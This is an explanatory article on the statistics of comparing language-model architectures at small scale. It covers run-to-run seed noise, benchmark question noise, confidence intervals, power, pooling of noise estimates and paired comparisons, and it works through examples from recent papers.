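# Comparing model architectures at small scale: measurement noise, few training runs and what benchmark differences can show

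## What a small-scale comparison of architectures can and cannot tell you

A neural network's architecture is its structure, meaning which computations it performs, in what order, and how its layers pass information from one word to the next. Architecture is separate from the network's size, training data and training settings. Researchers judge new architectures mostly by experiment, since theory rarely settles which of two will learn better. The largest models cost too much to train twice, so the experiments use small ones. At that size, the gap in scores between two architectures is often no larger than the gap between two runs of the same architecture. This problem affects neural networks generally, but the richest recent evidence comes from language models.

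### Models, tokens and training

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and 4,000 of them fill about six pages. The model's predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Pretraining starts with random parameters and adjusts them slightly after each batch of text to improve the predictions. The pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token.

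Before a training run starts, the researcher has to choose several things, including a seed and hyperparameters. The seed is a number that fixes the random parts of the run, mainly the starting parameters and the order of the text. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters.

Most large language models are Transformers. For each token, a Transformer uses attention to compute a weighted combination of all the earlier tokens, and doubling the length of the passage roughly quadruples that work. A linear model instead compresses the earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size, which it updates at each token. The computation per token stays constant as the text grows, but exact recall suffers because many facts share that memory. Well-known linear models include Mamba2, gated linear attention (GLA) and Gated DeltaNet (GDN),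 which differ mainly in how they update the memory. GLA fades the old content and adds the new, while GDN retrieves what the memory already holds for the current token and writes only the correction.

### The usual experiment

A researcher takes an established design as the baseline, changes one part of it, and trains both versions at small size on the same text. The researcher then tests both on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. The researcher publishes the version with the higher average score, adopts it or trains it at a larger size.

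Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz followed this pattern at NVIDIA in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026). GDN uses a single number to control both how much old memory to erase and how much new content to write, and their design separates the two. They trained it and its rivals with one recipe, at 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a size common enough in published architecture research to be called academic scale. Averaged over nine benchmarks, GDN scored 52.07 and the new design 53.11. The new design lost 1.5 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and gained 3.6 and 3.1 points on the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. Those two halves supply about 70% of the net gain. The team then trained hybrids of linear layers and attention with 31.6 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, and the new design beat the two linear rivals they tested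 by 1.4 and 2.5 points.

*MDN* (2026) proposes another model related to GDN and makes the same kind of comparison at 400 million and 1.3 billion parameters, against a Transformer and four linear models trained on the same number of tokens.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a "highest number is best" mentality, in which authors put the best score in a table in bold without necessarily testing whether its lead could be due to chance.

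### What a run costs

The main reason for this practice is cost. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, reports the time taken by 64 pretraining runs in hours on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Training a 1-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens took about 5,200 GPU-hours, and training an 8-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens cost roughly $100,000. The other figures below are calculated from that rate and that price.

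| Model size | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 680 | $1,700 |
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 7,000 | $17,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 40,000 | $100,000 |

Few groups can afford to repeat a $100,000 run to check whether the result changes. Allen-Zhu trained each model at two or three learning rates and did not repeat seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) ran most configurations once, because its experiments at 3 billion parameters alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens. It added two more seeds only for the configuration most important to its conclusions. Repetition is possible at smaller budgets, though. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results as averages over seeds, for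 models of 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters.

Deciding from small runs is therefore reasonable. As *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes, developers do this for data and training methods as well as for architectures. Limited compute is a weaker reason for relying on a single small run, because ten runs at academic scale use about as much compute as one run of the same model on a trillion tokens.

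### Reading a gap of 1.1 points

Suppose two designs, trained once each, score 52.0 and 53.1 on a benchmark. Suppose also that the baseline's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 point across many training runs with different seeds.

The standard deviation measures how far a single result typically lies from the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of runs land within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. With a standard deviation of 1 point, a baseline whose long-run average is 52.0 would usually score between 50 and 54, so a score of 53.1 would not be unusual.

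The standard error measures the uncertainty of an estimate. For the average of several runs, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so averaging four runs halves it. The gap between two designs includes the uncertainty of both. If one run of either design has a standard error of 1.0 points, the gap between single runs has a standard error of √(1.0² + 1.0²), or about 1.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For an observed gap of 1.1 points, it runs from −1.7 to +3.9, so the new design could be almost four points better or nearly two points worse.

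A gap between two designs is statistically significant at the conventional 5% level if two equal designs would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. Equivalently, the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. In the example, two equal designs would differ by 1.1 points or more, in either direction, about 44% of the time.

Power is the probability that an experiment will find a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. If the new design is truly 1.1 points better, one run of each design has a power of about 12%, so the researcher would miss the improvement about seven times out of eight. Thirteen runs of each design would raise the power to 80%, the usual target.

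These calculations need the standard deviation, which one run per design cannot provide. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), compares estimating it to calibrating a ruler by measuring the same object twice before claiming that two objects differ in length. By its own account, the study had been reporting differences too small for its measurements to resolve. The figure of 1.0 is only an illustration for one benchmark. An average over nine benchmarks usually varies less than its parts, so the 44% and the 12% do not apply to the published result for Gated DeltaNet-2.

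### What can produce the gap

At least five things could lie behind the 1.1 points:

- The new design may really learn better, which is what the researcher hopes to find out.
- The seed may have favoured one run: Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, trained one Transformer at academic scale with eight seeds and saw scores vary by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, 3 on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, and 1 to 3 on similar benchmarks.
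- Training may have stopped at a lucky moment, since Heineman and colleagues found that scores on the hard half of ARC ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions of 1-billion-parameter training.
- The benchmark may happen to contain questions that suit one model, a risk that grows as benchmarks shrink: *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a model that answers half of 164 questions correctly.
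- The researcher may have given the new design better settings than the baseline; when Hu and colleagues stored a baseline's weights at higher numerical precision, a rival method's lead in loss fell from 0.031 to 0.009, and longer training reversed it.

A table with one run per design combines the effects of the seed, the choice of questions and unequal tuning into a single number, from which they can't be separated. More seeds average out the luck of the seed, and more questions reduce the luck of the questions, but neither corrects unequal tuning, which biases every run in the same direction. Thirteen runs of a badly tuned baseline will produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong gap. Luck can also hide a real improvement as easily as it can produce a false one.

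### Equal, or unresolved

When an experiment finds no significant difference between two designs, it may mean that the designs are equal or that the comparison is too uncertain to show which is better. Allen-Zhu argues that if two designs finish less than a point apart, a researcher should often conclude that "this experiment cannot tell them apart", not that they are equivalent. Most mistakes in interpreting small-scale comparisons come from treating an uncertain result as evidence that the designs are equal.

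The confidence interval shows whether an experiment has ruled out a large difference or was too imprecise to do so. If the measured gap is 0.2 points with an interval from −0.3 to +0.7, the gap is not significant because the interval contains zero, but the experiment has ruled out any difference as large as one point. An interval from −1.7 to +3.9 also contains zero, so the result could also be reported as "no significant difference", even though it rules out very little.

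To claim equality, a researcher has to do more than fail to find a difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that compressed models perform as well as their originals, lists the requirements: a margin declared in advance, a test, and a sample large enough to rule out a true difference larger than the margin. The standard procedure, which *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) applies to a different question about language models, uses two one-sided tests, one to exclude a difference above the upper margin and one to exclude a difference below the lower margin. Both must succeed to support a claim of equality. This takes at least as many runs as finding a difference. With the standard deviation of 1.0 from the example and a margin of one point, a researcher would need six runs of each design even if the two averages were identical.

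Equal scores are weak evidence that two models behave the same way. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* reports 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its baseline. In 128 of them, the two models got different sets of questions right.

A comparison can also be unresolved on one measure and settled on another. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) compares four small architectures with ten seeds each. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, the designs differed by less than a point, while the seeds of a single design had a standard deviation of about 0.6. Most of the differences between designs were not significant. The paper rightly does not call the designs equal on BLiMP, because it had not declared a margin for equivalence. In the same runs, every pair of designs differed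 in loss on held-out text, with p-values below one in ten billion. This is a good reason to name the measure when calling a comparison unresolved.

Small experiments can still detect large differences between architectures. At academic scale, Allen-Zhu found that GLA performed poorly without a short convolution (a component that mixes neighbouring tokens), and that linear models trailed Transformers at retrieving facts from passages of 500 tokens or fewer. Noise hid smaller differences, including the benefit to Transformers of Canon layers (small added layers that mix each token with the three before it). That benefit became measurable only at a trillion tokens or more, so a researcher who took the small-scale result to mean that Canon layers made no difference would have discarded a useful design.

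### The order of work

The researcher first measures how much the baseline's score varies between identical runs, then uses that variation to calculate the smallest difference that the budgeted number of runs could detect. If that difference is larger than any gain the new design could plausibly bring, the experiment needs changing before it is run, starting with the choice of benchmarks, since some respond at small scale while scores on others stay near random guessing. The researcher then tunes the baseline and the new design with equal effort before comparing them. If a difference remains, it has been shown only for small models, so it needs a check at a larger size. Finally, the researcher decides whether to adopt the design, drop it or pay for more runs, and has to be prepared to accept that the result is unresolved.

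## Measuring how much scores differ between identical training runs

The example in which two designs scored 52.0 and 53.1 used an assumed standard deviation of 1.0 point for the baseline's scores. To measure the standard deviation instead, the researcher trains the baseline several times, changing only the seed. The model size, training text, number of tokens and hyperparameters are the same as in the real comparison. Every run stops at the same step, and every model answers the same questions, with the same prompts and scoring code.

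For each benchmark, the researcher then calculates the standard deviation of the scores. If n runs have scores x₁ to xₙ with an average of x̄, the standard deviation s is

s = √[ ((x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²) / (n − 1) ]

The divisor is n − 1 instead of n because a few scores tend to lie closer to their own average than to the design's long-run average. The result, s, estimates the run-to-run noise on that benchmark. An average over several benchmarks needs its own s, calculated from each run's average, because a seed that lowers the score on one benchmark may lower others too.

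*Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) applies this procedure to a Transformer variant with 5.5 million parameters. Five runs had an average perplexity of 13.85 (perplexity is the pretraining loss on another scale, and lower is better), with a standard deviation of 0.046. The run used in an earlier experiment in the paper was the worst of the five. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.065, √2 times that standard deviation, and has to reach about 0.13 to be significant at the 5% level. The paper's noise floor of 0.046 for any claim that rests on one seed is therefore too low. All five runs also used the training text in the same order, so the standard deviation reflects only differences in the starting parameters.

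### Results from repeated runs

Allen-Zhu ran the eight-seed experiment at academic scale on a standard Transformer. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA and 3 on BoolQ. Tests in which the model writes out its answer were even noisier. Scores varied by up to 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, which both require the model to give facts contained in a document, and by 3 to 5 points on similar tests. Scores on HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most likely ending for a passage, stayed relatively steady, as did perplexity on Wikipedia text. At the prices given earlier, eight such runs cost about $14,000.

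These figures are the differences between the highest and lowest scores, which can grow but not shrink as runs are added. If scores follow a bell curve, eight runs span about 2.8 standard deviations on average. The 4-point range on LAMBADA therefore suggests a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the 9-point range on FDA suggests about 3.2.

Allen-Zhu concludes that only differences larger than these ranges are meaningful. When each design has one run, this rule is close to the usual significance test, which requires a gap of 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, standard deviations. The two agree because eight seeds also span about 2.8 standard deviations on average. Three seeds span only 1.7 on average, so a researcher who used their range as the threshold would treat roughly a quarter of the gaps between equal designs as meaningful.

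An older experiment used larger models. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. They changed only the starting parameters and kept the text in the same order. The finished models had these scores on six of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation |
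|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest ending | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.39 |
| SIQA | Reasoning about social situations | 1,954 | 46.7 | 0.51 |
| ARC, hard half | School science | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 |
| COPA | Choosing a cause or effect | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 |

The same ten models were 17 times as noisy on COPA as on HellaSwag, so researchers cannot use one benchmark's noise figure for another. A half-point gap that would be large on HellaSwag would be meaningless on COPA. The noise also changes during training. On HumanEval, the standard deviation averaged 1.11 across the 21 checkpoints that Madaan and colleagues tested, but it was 1.75 at the end of training.

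The widest set of repeated runs covers smaller models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended Pythia, an open family of language models, to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed both the starting parameters and how the text was grouped into batches. Accuracy was mostly consistent within a size. The exceptions were two of the ten largest models, which had loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss during training) and finished more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. A researcher who trains each design only once could get such a run without knowing it was unusual.

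Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of training runs that differed only in seed and found that the runs had similar accuracy but answered different questions correctly. Agreement between the runs' answers settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means two models always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

Such hidden differences can become visible when the models learn something new. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small Transformers on artificial statements about the positions of cities, again changing only the seed. The final losses all fell within a band of 5%. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new geometric task. Each training question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two groups. Test accuracy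 ranged from 7% to 50%. Because the task is artificial and the models are tiny, this range is weak evidence about ordinary benchmarks. But it shows that a small standard deviation in loss doesn't guarantee a small one in other scores, so a researcher has to measure the noise on the score that will decide the comparison.

### How uncertain the noise estimate is

A standard deviation calculated from a few runs is a rough estimate of the true standard deviation σ, the value we would get from an unlimited number of runs. If the scores are normally distributed and s is the sample standard deviation of n runs, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, this quantity lies between 0.0506 and 7.38 in 95% of experiments. Solving for σ gives a 95% confidence interval from √(2/7.38) = 0.52 to √(2/0.0506) = 6.3 times s.

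| Number of runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, if the estimate is 1.0 point |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 6 | 0.6 to 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 |

The intervals extend much further above the estimate than below it because a few runs can easily score close together by chance. The estimated standard deviation has a 22% chance of being less than half the true value with three runs, and about a 6% chance with six. An estimate that is too small makes chance differences look like improvements. Tests for small samples, such as the t-test, account for this by requiring a larger gap when there are few runs, but using one does not correct other calculations that treat the estimate as exact.

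*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows how imprecisely three runs can measure noise. It reports scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 from three fine-tuning runs of one configuration, which give a standard deviation of 4.4 points. By the formula, the true standard deviation could be anywhere between 2.3 and 28 points. With only the runs that scored 76.2 and 76.4, the estimate would have been 0.14 points, about one-thirtieth as large.

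Even that wide interval assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which they may not. The paper suggests that the low score looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. In such a failure, a run loses accuracy on logic questions and stops following the required answer format. If about one run in ten fails this way, a researcher who trains three models has a 73% chance of seeing no failure, so it helps to publish every run's score alongside the standard deviation. Dropping a failed run is defensible only under a rule set in advance, such as excluding any run with a loss spike, and only if the same rule applies to both designs. Otherwise the researcher may hide that one design fails more often, which is a real weakness.

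### Separating starting parameters from data order

A researcher can measure how much of the noise comes from the starting parameters and how much from the order of the training text by giving each its own random seed, then varying one seed while holding the other fixed.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measures this variation in models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens, using five runs for each condition. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both changed. If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add, and changing both would give a standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105, which is higher than the measured 0.0082. The paper connects this to earlier findings that a small disturbance can cause most of the variation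 in a model's final loss. On that account, any small change alters the course of training, and a second change adds little variation. Five runs cannot establish this on their own, because the 95% interval around 0.0082 runs from about 0.005 to 0.024 and includes 0.0105.

Allen-Zhu found something similar at academic scale. In a more controlled version of the eight-seed experiment, he kept the data order fixed and changed only the starting parameters, and benchmark scores still varied substantially. Giving every model the same text in the same order therefore does not make single runs comparable. It is still a sensible precaution, and Allen-Zhu takes it for all his designs.

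To test whether particular starting parameters suit a particular data order, a researcher has to train every combination of several sets of starting parameters and several data orders. Changing one source at a time cannot show this. Starting parameters that are good in general will produce models that do well under every order, and the same holds for a good order across all the starting parameters. Any remaining variation comes from how particular starting parameters and orders combine.

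Yang and Park took ten of their runs and combined each run's starting parameters with each run's data order. A run's original score didn't predict how well its starting parameters would do with other orders, or how well its order would do with other starting parameters, because good results depended on the combination. They measured accuracy after fine-tuning in a small artificial setting, and nobody has shown that the finding holds for benchmark scores at academic scale. If it does, a data order that gives the baseline a high score may not do the same for the new design, and using the same order for both will cancel little of the noise.

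The simplest way to compare architectures is to change both the initialization and the data order in every run. The standard deviation then includes all the variation that comes from changing the seed, and this takes no more compute than changing only one of the two. Runs with a fixed data order show only how the design performs on that order, and their standard deviation may be too small for any broader claim.

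### Using checkpoints instead of new runs

Researchers can also measure noise without extra training. Most training runs save checkpoints, which are copies of the model taken at regular intervals. Benchmark scores still rise and fall between checkpoints late in training, as they did on the hard half of ARC. Checkpoint noise is the standard deviation of the scores over the last few checkpoints.

Heineman and colleagues tested whether checkpoint noise could stand in for run-to-run noise. They trained twenty models with 1 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens each. Ten differed only in their starting parameters and ten only in their data order. Training took 23,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $57,000 at the hourly rate used earlier. Benchmarks with high checkpoint noise also tended to have high run-to-run noise. The R², which measures how closely points follow a straight line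 and equals 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order. The team therefore adopted checkpoint noise as their standard measure and use it to calculate a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio.

Their result supports using checkpoint noise to identify noisy benchmarks, but it does not show that checkpoint noise and run-to-run noise are equal in size. If run-to-run noise were exactly three times the checkpoint noise on every benchmark, R² would be 1. Using checkpoint noise in place of run-to-run noise would still underestimate the uncertainty threefold.

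Heineman and colleagues also separated the two kinds of noise by averaging each run's scores over its last 20 checkpoints before comparing seeds, which removes much of the rise and fall within a run. Most published comparisons use only the final checkpoint, whose score contains both kinds. If a is the standard deviation between the runs' underlying levels and c is the standard deviation of the checkpoint noise, final scores have a standard deviation of √(a² + c²). With a = 1.0 and c = 0.5 points, that is about 1.1 points, more than twice the checkpoint noise alone.

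Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other because they share nearly all of their training. If the correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.8 and falls off steadily with distance, five neighbouring checkpoints will show, on average, only about a third of the true variance, which makes the standard deviation roughly 40% too small. Learning rates that shrink towards zero make this worse, since the last checkpoints of such a run are almost the same model. Spacing the checkpoints further apart helps, but a wide window may include real learning, which inflates the estimate.

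Heineman and colleagues assumed that checkpoints are independent when they calculated how many to use, and they also checked the number by resampling. They drew random subsets from 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model and measured how often a subset's standard deviation came within 20% of the standard deviation for all 30. For the hard half of ARC, this happened with 44% of subsets of 5 and 98% of subsets of 20. The 98% figure is inflated because a subset of 20 contains two thirds of the checkpoints it is compared with. The standard deviation of 20 new, independent scores would come within 20% of the true value only about 78% of the time. Random subsets also mix early and late checkpoints, so the test cannot show how much less accurate the estimate would be with five consecutive checkpoints.

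*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tests a short warm-up on artificial sequences before ordinary pretraining, and scores a checkpoint of each model every 1,000 steps. It calls a gain stable if the average gain over the second half of training exceeds the standard deviation across those checkpoints. This guards against relying on one unusually good checkpoint, but most of its configurations had only one run, so the gain could still come from the random seed. A seed that raised every checkpoint's score by a similar amount would produce a gain that counts as stable.

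Another shortcut repeats only the end of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) takes a model with 1.6 billion parameters at 90% of its training and finishes it three times, each time on different text. The two additional finishes take a fifth of the compute of a full run. The three averages over ten benchmarks were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, a standard deviation of 0.1, while scores on one test of common sense ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. The three models share their starting parameters and the first 144 billion of their 160 billion tokens, so the experiment leaves out variation that arose before the split, and 0.1 is best read as a lower limit on the run-to-run noise.

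Checkpoint noise is most useful for ruling out benchmarks that are too noisy to use before training with multiple seeds, and for very large models that are too expensive to train twice. A researcher with a few full runs can also calibrate it by calculating the ratio of run-to-run noise to checkpoint noise on several benchmarks, then applying the typical ratio to other models of similar size and training schedule. Without this calibration, a gap larger than the checkpoint noise is weak evidence that one design is better.

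### Pooling the noise from several experiments

Researchers can also get a better estimate from runs that they already have. If several designs have similar run-to-run noise, each group of repeated runs provides information about the same quantity. The researcher measures each run against the average of its own design, so that real differences between designs do not count as noise, and then combines the groups:

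pooled s² = [ (n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂² + … ] / [ (n₁ − 1) + (n₂ − 1) + … ]

The formula averages the squared standard deviations, giving more weight to groups with more runs. Its denominator is the pooled number of degrees of freedom, which replaces n − 1 in the chi-squared calculation.

*ReScraper* (2026) reports how much scores vary between seeds, though it compares two ways of cleaning web text instead of two architectures. It trains a 400-million-parameter model with five seeds on each version of the text. The standard deviations of the overall benchmark score were 0.00387 and 0.00356, which pool to 0.00372 with eight degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.7 to 1.9 times the pooled estimate, compared with 0.6 to 2.9 times for either group alone. Averaging over five seeds also gives a more reliable estimate of the improvement, 0.0123 instead of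 the 0.0140 in the paper's main table, which uses one run of each version. The smaller difference is still clearly significant.

Many small groups of identical runs can be used to estimate the noise as well as a few large groups. A single group of three runs estimates it only to within a factor of about six, but pooling twelve such groups would provide 24 degrees of freedom and an interval of 0.8 to 1.4 times the estimate. Hu and colleagues publish the loss for each seed behind their averages, so other researchers can pool the results this way. A laboratory that repeats a few runs in every project can build up a good estimate of the noise without running a separate experiment to measure it.

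A pooled estimate is reliable only if the groups of runs are equally noisy, which is hard to test when the groups are small. With five runs each, one design's standard deviation has to be about 3.1 times the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. A new design may well be less stable than the baseline, so it needs repeated runs of its own, which also count towards the comparison. If only one design has loss spikes or failed runs, the researcher should estimate each design's noise separately.

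Pooling across model sizes needs more caution, because noise can change as models grow. *ReScraper* measures noise only at its smallest size, and describes this as common practice given the cost. Applying that estimate to larger models assumes the noise stays the same. It is safer to repeat a few runs at two or more sizes and pool only between sizes whose estimates are close and whose scores are well above random guessing. If the estimates clearly rise or fall with size, the researcher can fit a trend to them. If that is too expensive, using the largest available estimate is more cautious.

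Published runs can supply some of the missing measurements. Van der Wal and colleagues released about 7,000 checkpoints from their repeated runs, and Heineman and colleagues released their twenty models with the benchmark results. A researcher can score these models on a new benchmark without training any more. The resulting noise estimate is a reasonable starting point for planning an experiment on a Transformer of similar size and training length. It is a poor substitute for repeated runs of a linear model, whose noise may be quite different.

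## Accounting for the limited number of test questions

Repeated training runs show how much a score depends on the seed, but not how much it depends on the choice of questions, because every run answers the same ones. A benchmark contains only a small sample of the questions its creators could have written, and a different sample would give the same model a different score. A researcher who wants to know whether a design is better at science, and not just at 1,172 particular science questions, has to allow for this question noise.

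### The standard error of a benchmark score

Suppose a model would answer a share p of all possible questions correctly, and each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score on one randomly chosen question then averages p. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is the average squared distance from p. A right answer lies 1 − p above the average and occurs with probability p. A wrong answer lies p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance is therefore

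p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent questions add, so the number of right answers out of N has a variance of Np(1 − p). Dividing that number by N to get the score divides the variance by N². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

SE = √[ p(1 − p) / N ]

In practice, the researcher uses the observed score in place of p.

| Number of questions | Standard error at a score of 50% | Standard error at a score of 80% | 95% interval at a score of 50% |
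|---|---|---|---|
| 164 (the size of HumanEval) | 3.9 points | 3.1 points | ±7.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 (about the size of HellaSwag) | 0.5 points | 0.4 points | ±1.0 point |

The choice of test questions can add much more noise to a benchmark score than the variation between training runs does. On HellaSwag, the score of each of Madaan and colleagues' ten models has a standard error of about 0.46 points from the choice of questions, almost four times the standard deviation between the runs.

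*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models with reinforcement learning, describes a team that chose between checkpoints using 36 questions. With that few questions, a score near 50% has a 95% interval of about ±16 percentage points. When the team retested the best checkpoints on 500 questions, their scores fell by 7 to 11 points. Some fall was to be expected, since picking the highest of several noisy scores favours checkpoints that were lucky with the questions. The leading version stayed ahead, but by less than on the 36-question test.

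### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models answer different questions, the gap between their scores has a standard error about 1.4 times that of a single score, as with two separate training runs. If they answer the same questions, they share some of the luck, because an unusually easy set raises both scores. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by calculating the difference on each question, which is 1 if only model A is right, −1 if only model B is right and 0 otherwise. The variance of the difference is

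Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models tend to get the same questions right. The standard error of the gap is √[Var(A − B) / N].

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, publishes the counts needed to work through a real case. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, open models from Google and Meta, answered the hard half of ARC as follows:

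| | Llama right | Llama wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma right** | 616 | 100 | 716 |
| **Gemma wrong** | 78 | 378 | 456 |
| **Total** | 694 | 478 | 1,172 |

Gemma scored 61.1% and Llama 59.2%, a gap of 22 questions or 1.9 points. Their per-question variances are 0.238 and 0.242, which sum to about 0.48, so an unpaired comparison has a standard error of √(0.48 / 1,172), or 2.0 points. The covariance is the share of questions that both models got right minus the product of their scores, or 0.526 − 0.611 × 0.592 = 0.164. Subtracting twice the covariance from the summed variances leaves 0.15, which gives the paired comparison a standard error of 1.1 points. An unpaired comparison would need more than three times as many questions to be as precise. The paired 95% interval runs from −0.4 to +4.1 points and includes zero, so the comparison is unresolved.

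The 994 questions on which the models agree add nothing to the gap. If the models were equally good, each of the other 178 would be like a coin toss, and a split of 100 to 78 is not unusual for 178 tosses.

When two models have equal scores, pairing reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the correlation between their answers. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks. Across 40 comparisons of open models, Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by about half. Small models may gain less, because *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that models' results are nearly independent on multiple-choice tests where scores are close to random guessing, since two models rarely share their lucky guesses. Pairing also requires the result on every question,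 so researchers should save and publish those results as well as the averages.

### Question noise and prediction noise

Sida Wang, who wrote *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates question noise, which he calls data noise, from prediction noise. A model that writes out its answers usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. It may therefore answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If the model has a chance pᵢ of answering question i correctly, the variance of a single answer splits into two parts:

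p(1 − p) = (variance of pᵢ between questions) + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Question noise exists because some questions are harder than others. Prediction noise is a second source of noise, which the researcher can reduce by having the model answer each question several times and averaging the results.

Miller gives an example in which the chances pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Question noise then contributes 1/12 to the variance and prediction noise 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. Miller advises against making the model always choose its most probable token instead of sampling several answers. On a true-or-false test, the model would then always be right on questions where its chance was above one half and always be wrong on the rest, which would raise the variance between questions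 from 1/12 to 1/4.

Pairing mainly reduces question noise and averaging reduces prediction noise, so they work best together. Wang calculates the effect for two models that score about 50% on HumanEval:

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
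| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Many multiple-choice benchmarks compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, without sampling tokens. But Wang also counts variation between training steps as prediction noise, so averaging over checkpoints can still reduce it.

Wang demonstrates this with two training runs tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve fixing real software. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, and run B scored higher than run A throughout. To test the lead, Wang used the bootstrap, which imitates new samples of questions by repeatedly drawing 500 tasks from the original 500, with repeats allowed. In the unpaired version, run A came out ahead in many of the draws. Pairing the tasks gave a z-score (the gap divided by its standard error) of 1.7, below the 1.96 needed for significance. When Wang also averaged each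 task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the z-score rose to 3.5. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large, relative to its standard error, about once in 2,000 experiments.

The website that accompanies *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives a paired standard error of 1.9 points on this benchmark. With question noise alone, it would be 0.22 points. Question noise is this small because the same tasks are hard for closely related models. Two architectures trained from scratch will probably differ more in which tasks are hard for them. With enough averaging, even a trivial but consistent gap becomes statistically significant, so the researcher still has to decide how large a gap would matter.

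### A rule of thumb for published scores

After comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the paired standard error of a gap is usually close to the standard error of one model's score:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √[ p(1 − p) / N ]

He explains this with a simple model in which, on most questions, a language model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Half the variance of a single answer then comes from question noise and half from prediction noise. When two similar language models are compared, the question noise cancels because they share it, and their separate prediction noises add up to the variance of one model.

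With this rule, a reader can judge a published gap without the question-level results. If two designs score 52.0 and 53.1, the test would need about 7,900 questions for the gap to be significant. For the ARC comparison, the rule gives a standard error of 1.4 points, somewhat above the 1.1 calculated from the full counts. When both models are close to random guessing, it is safer to use the unpaired figure of 1.4 × SE(A).

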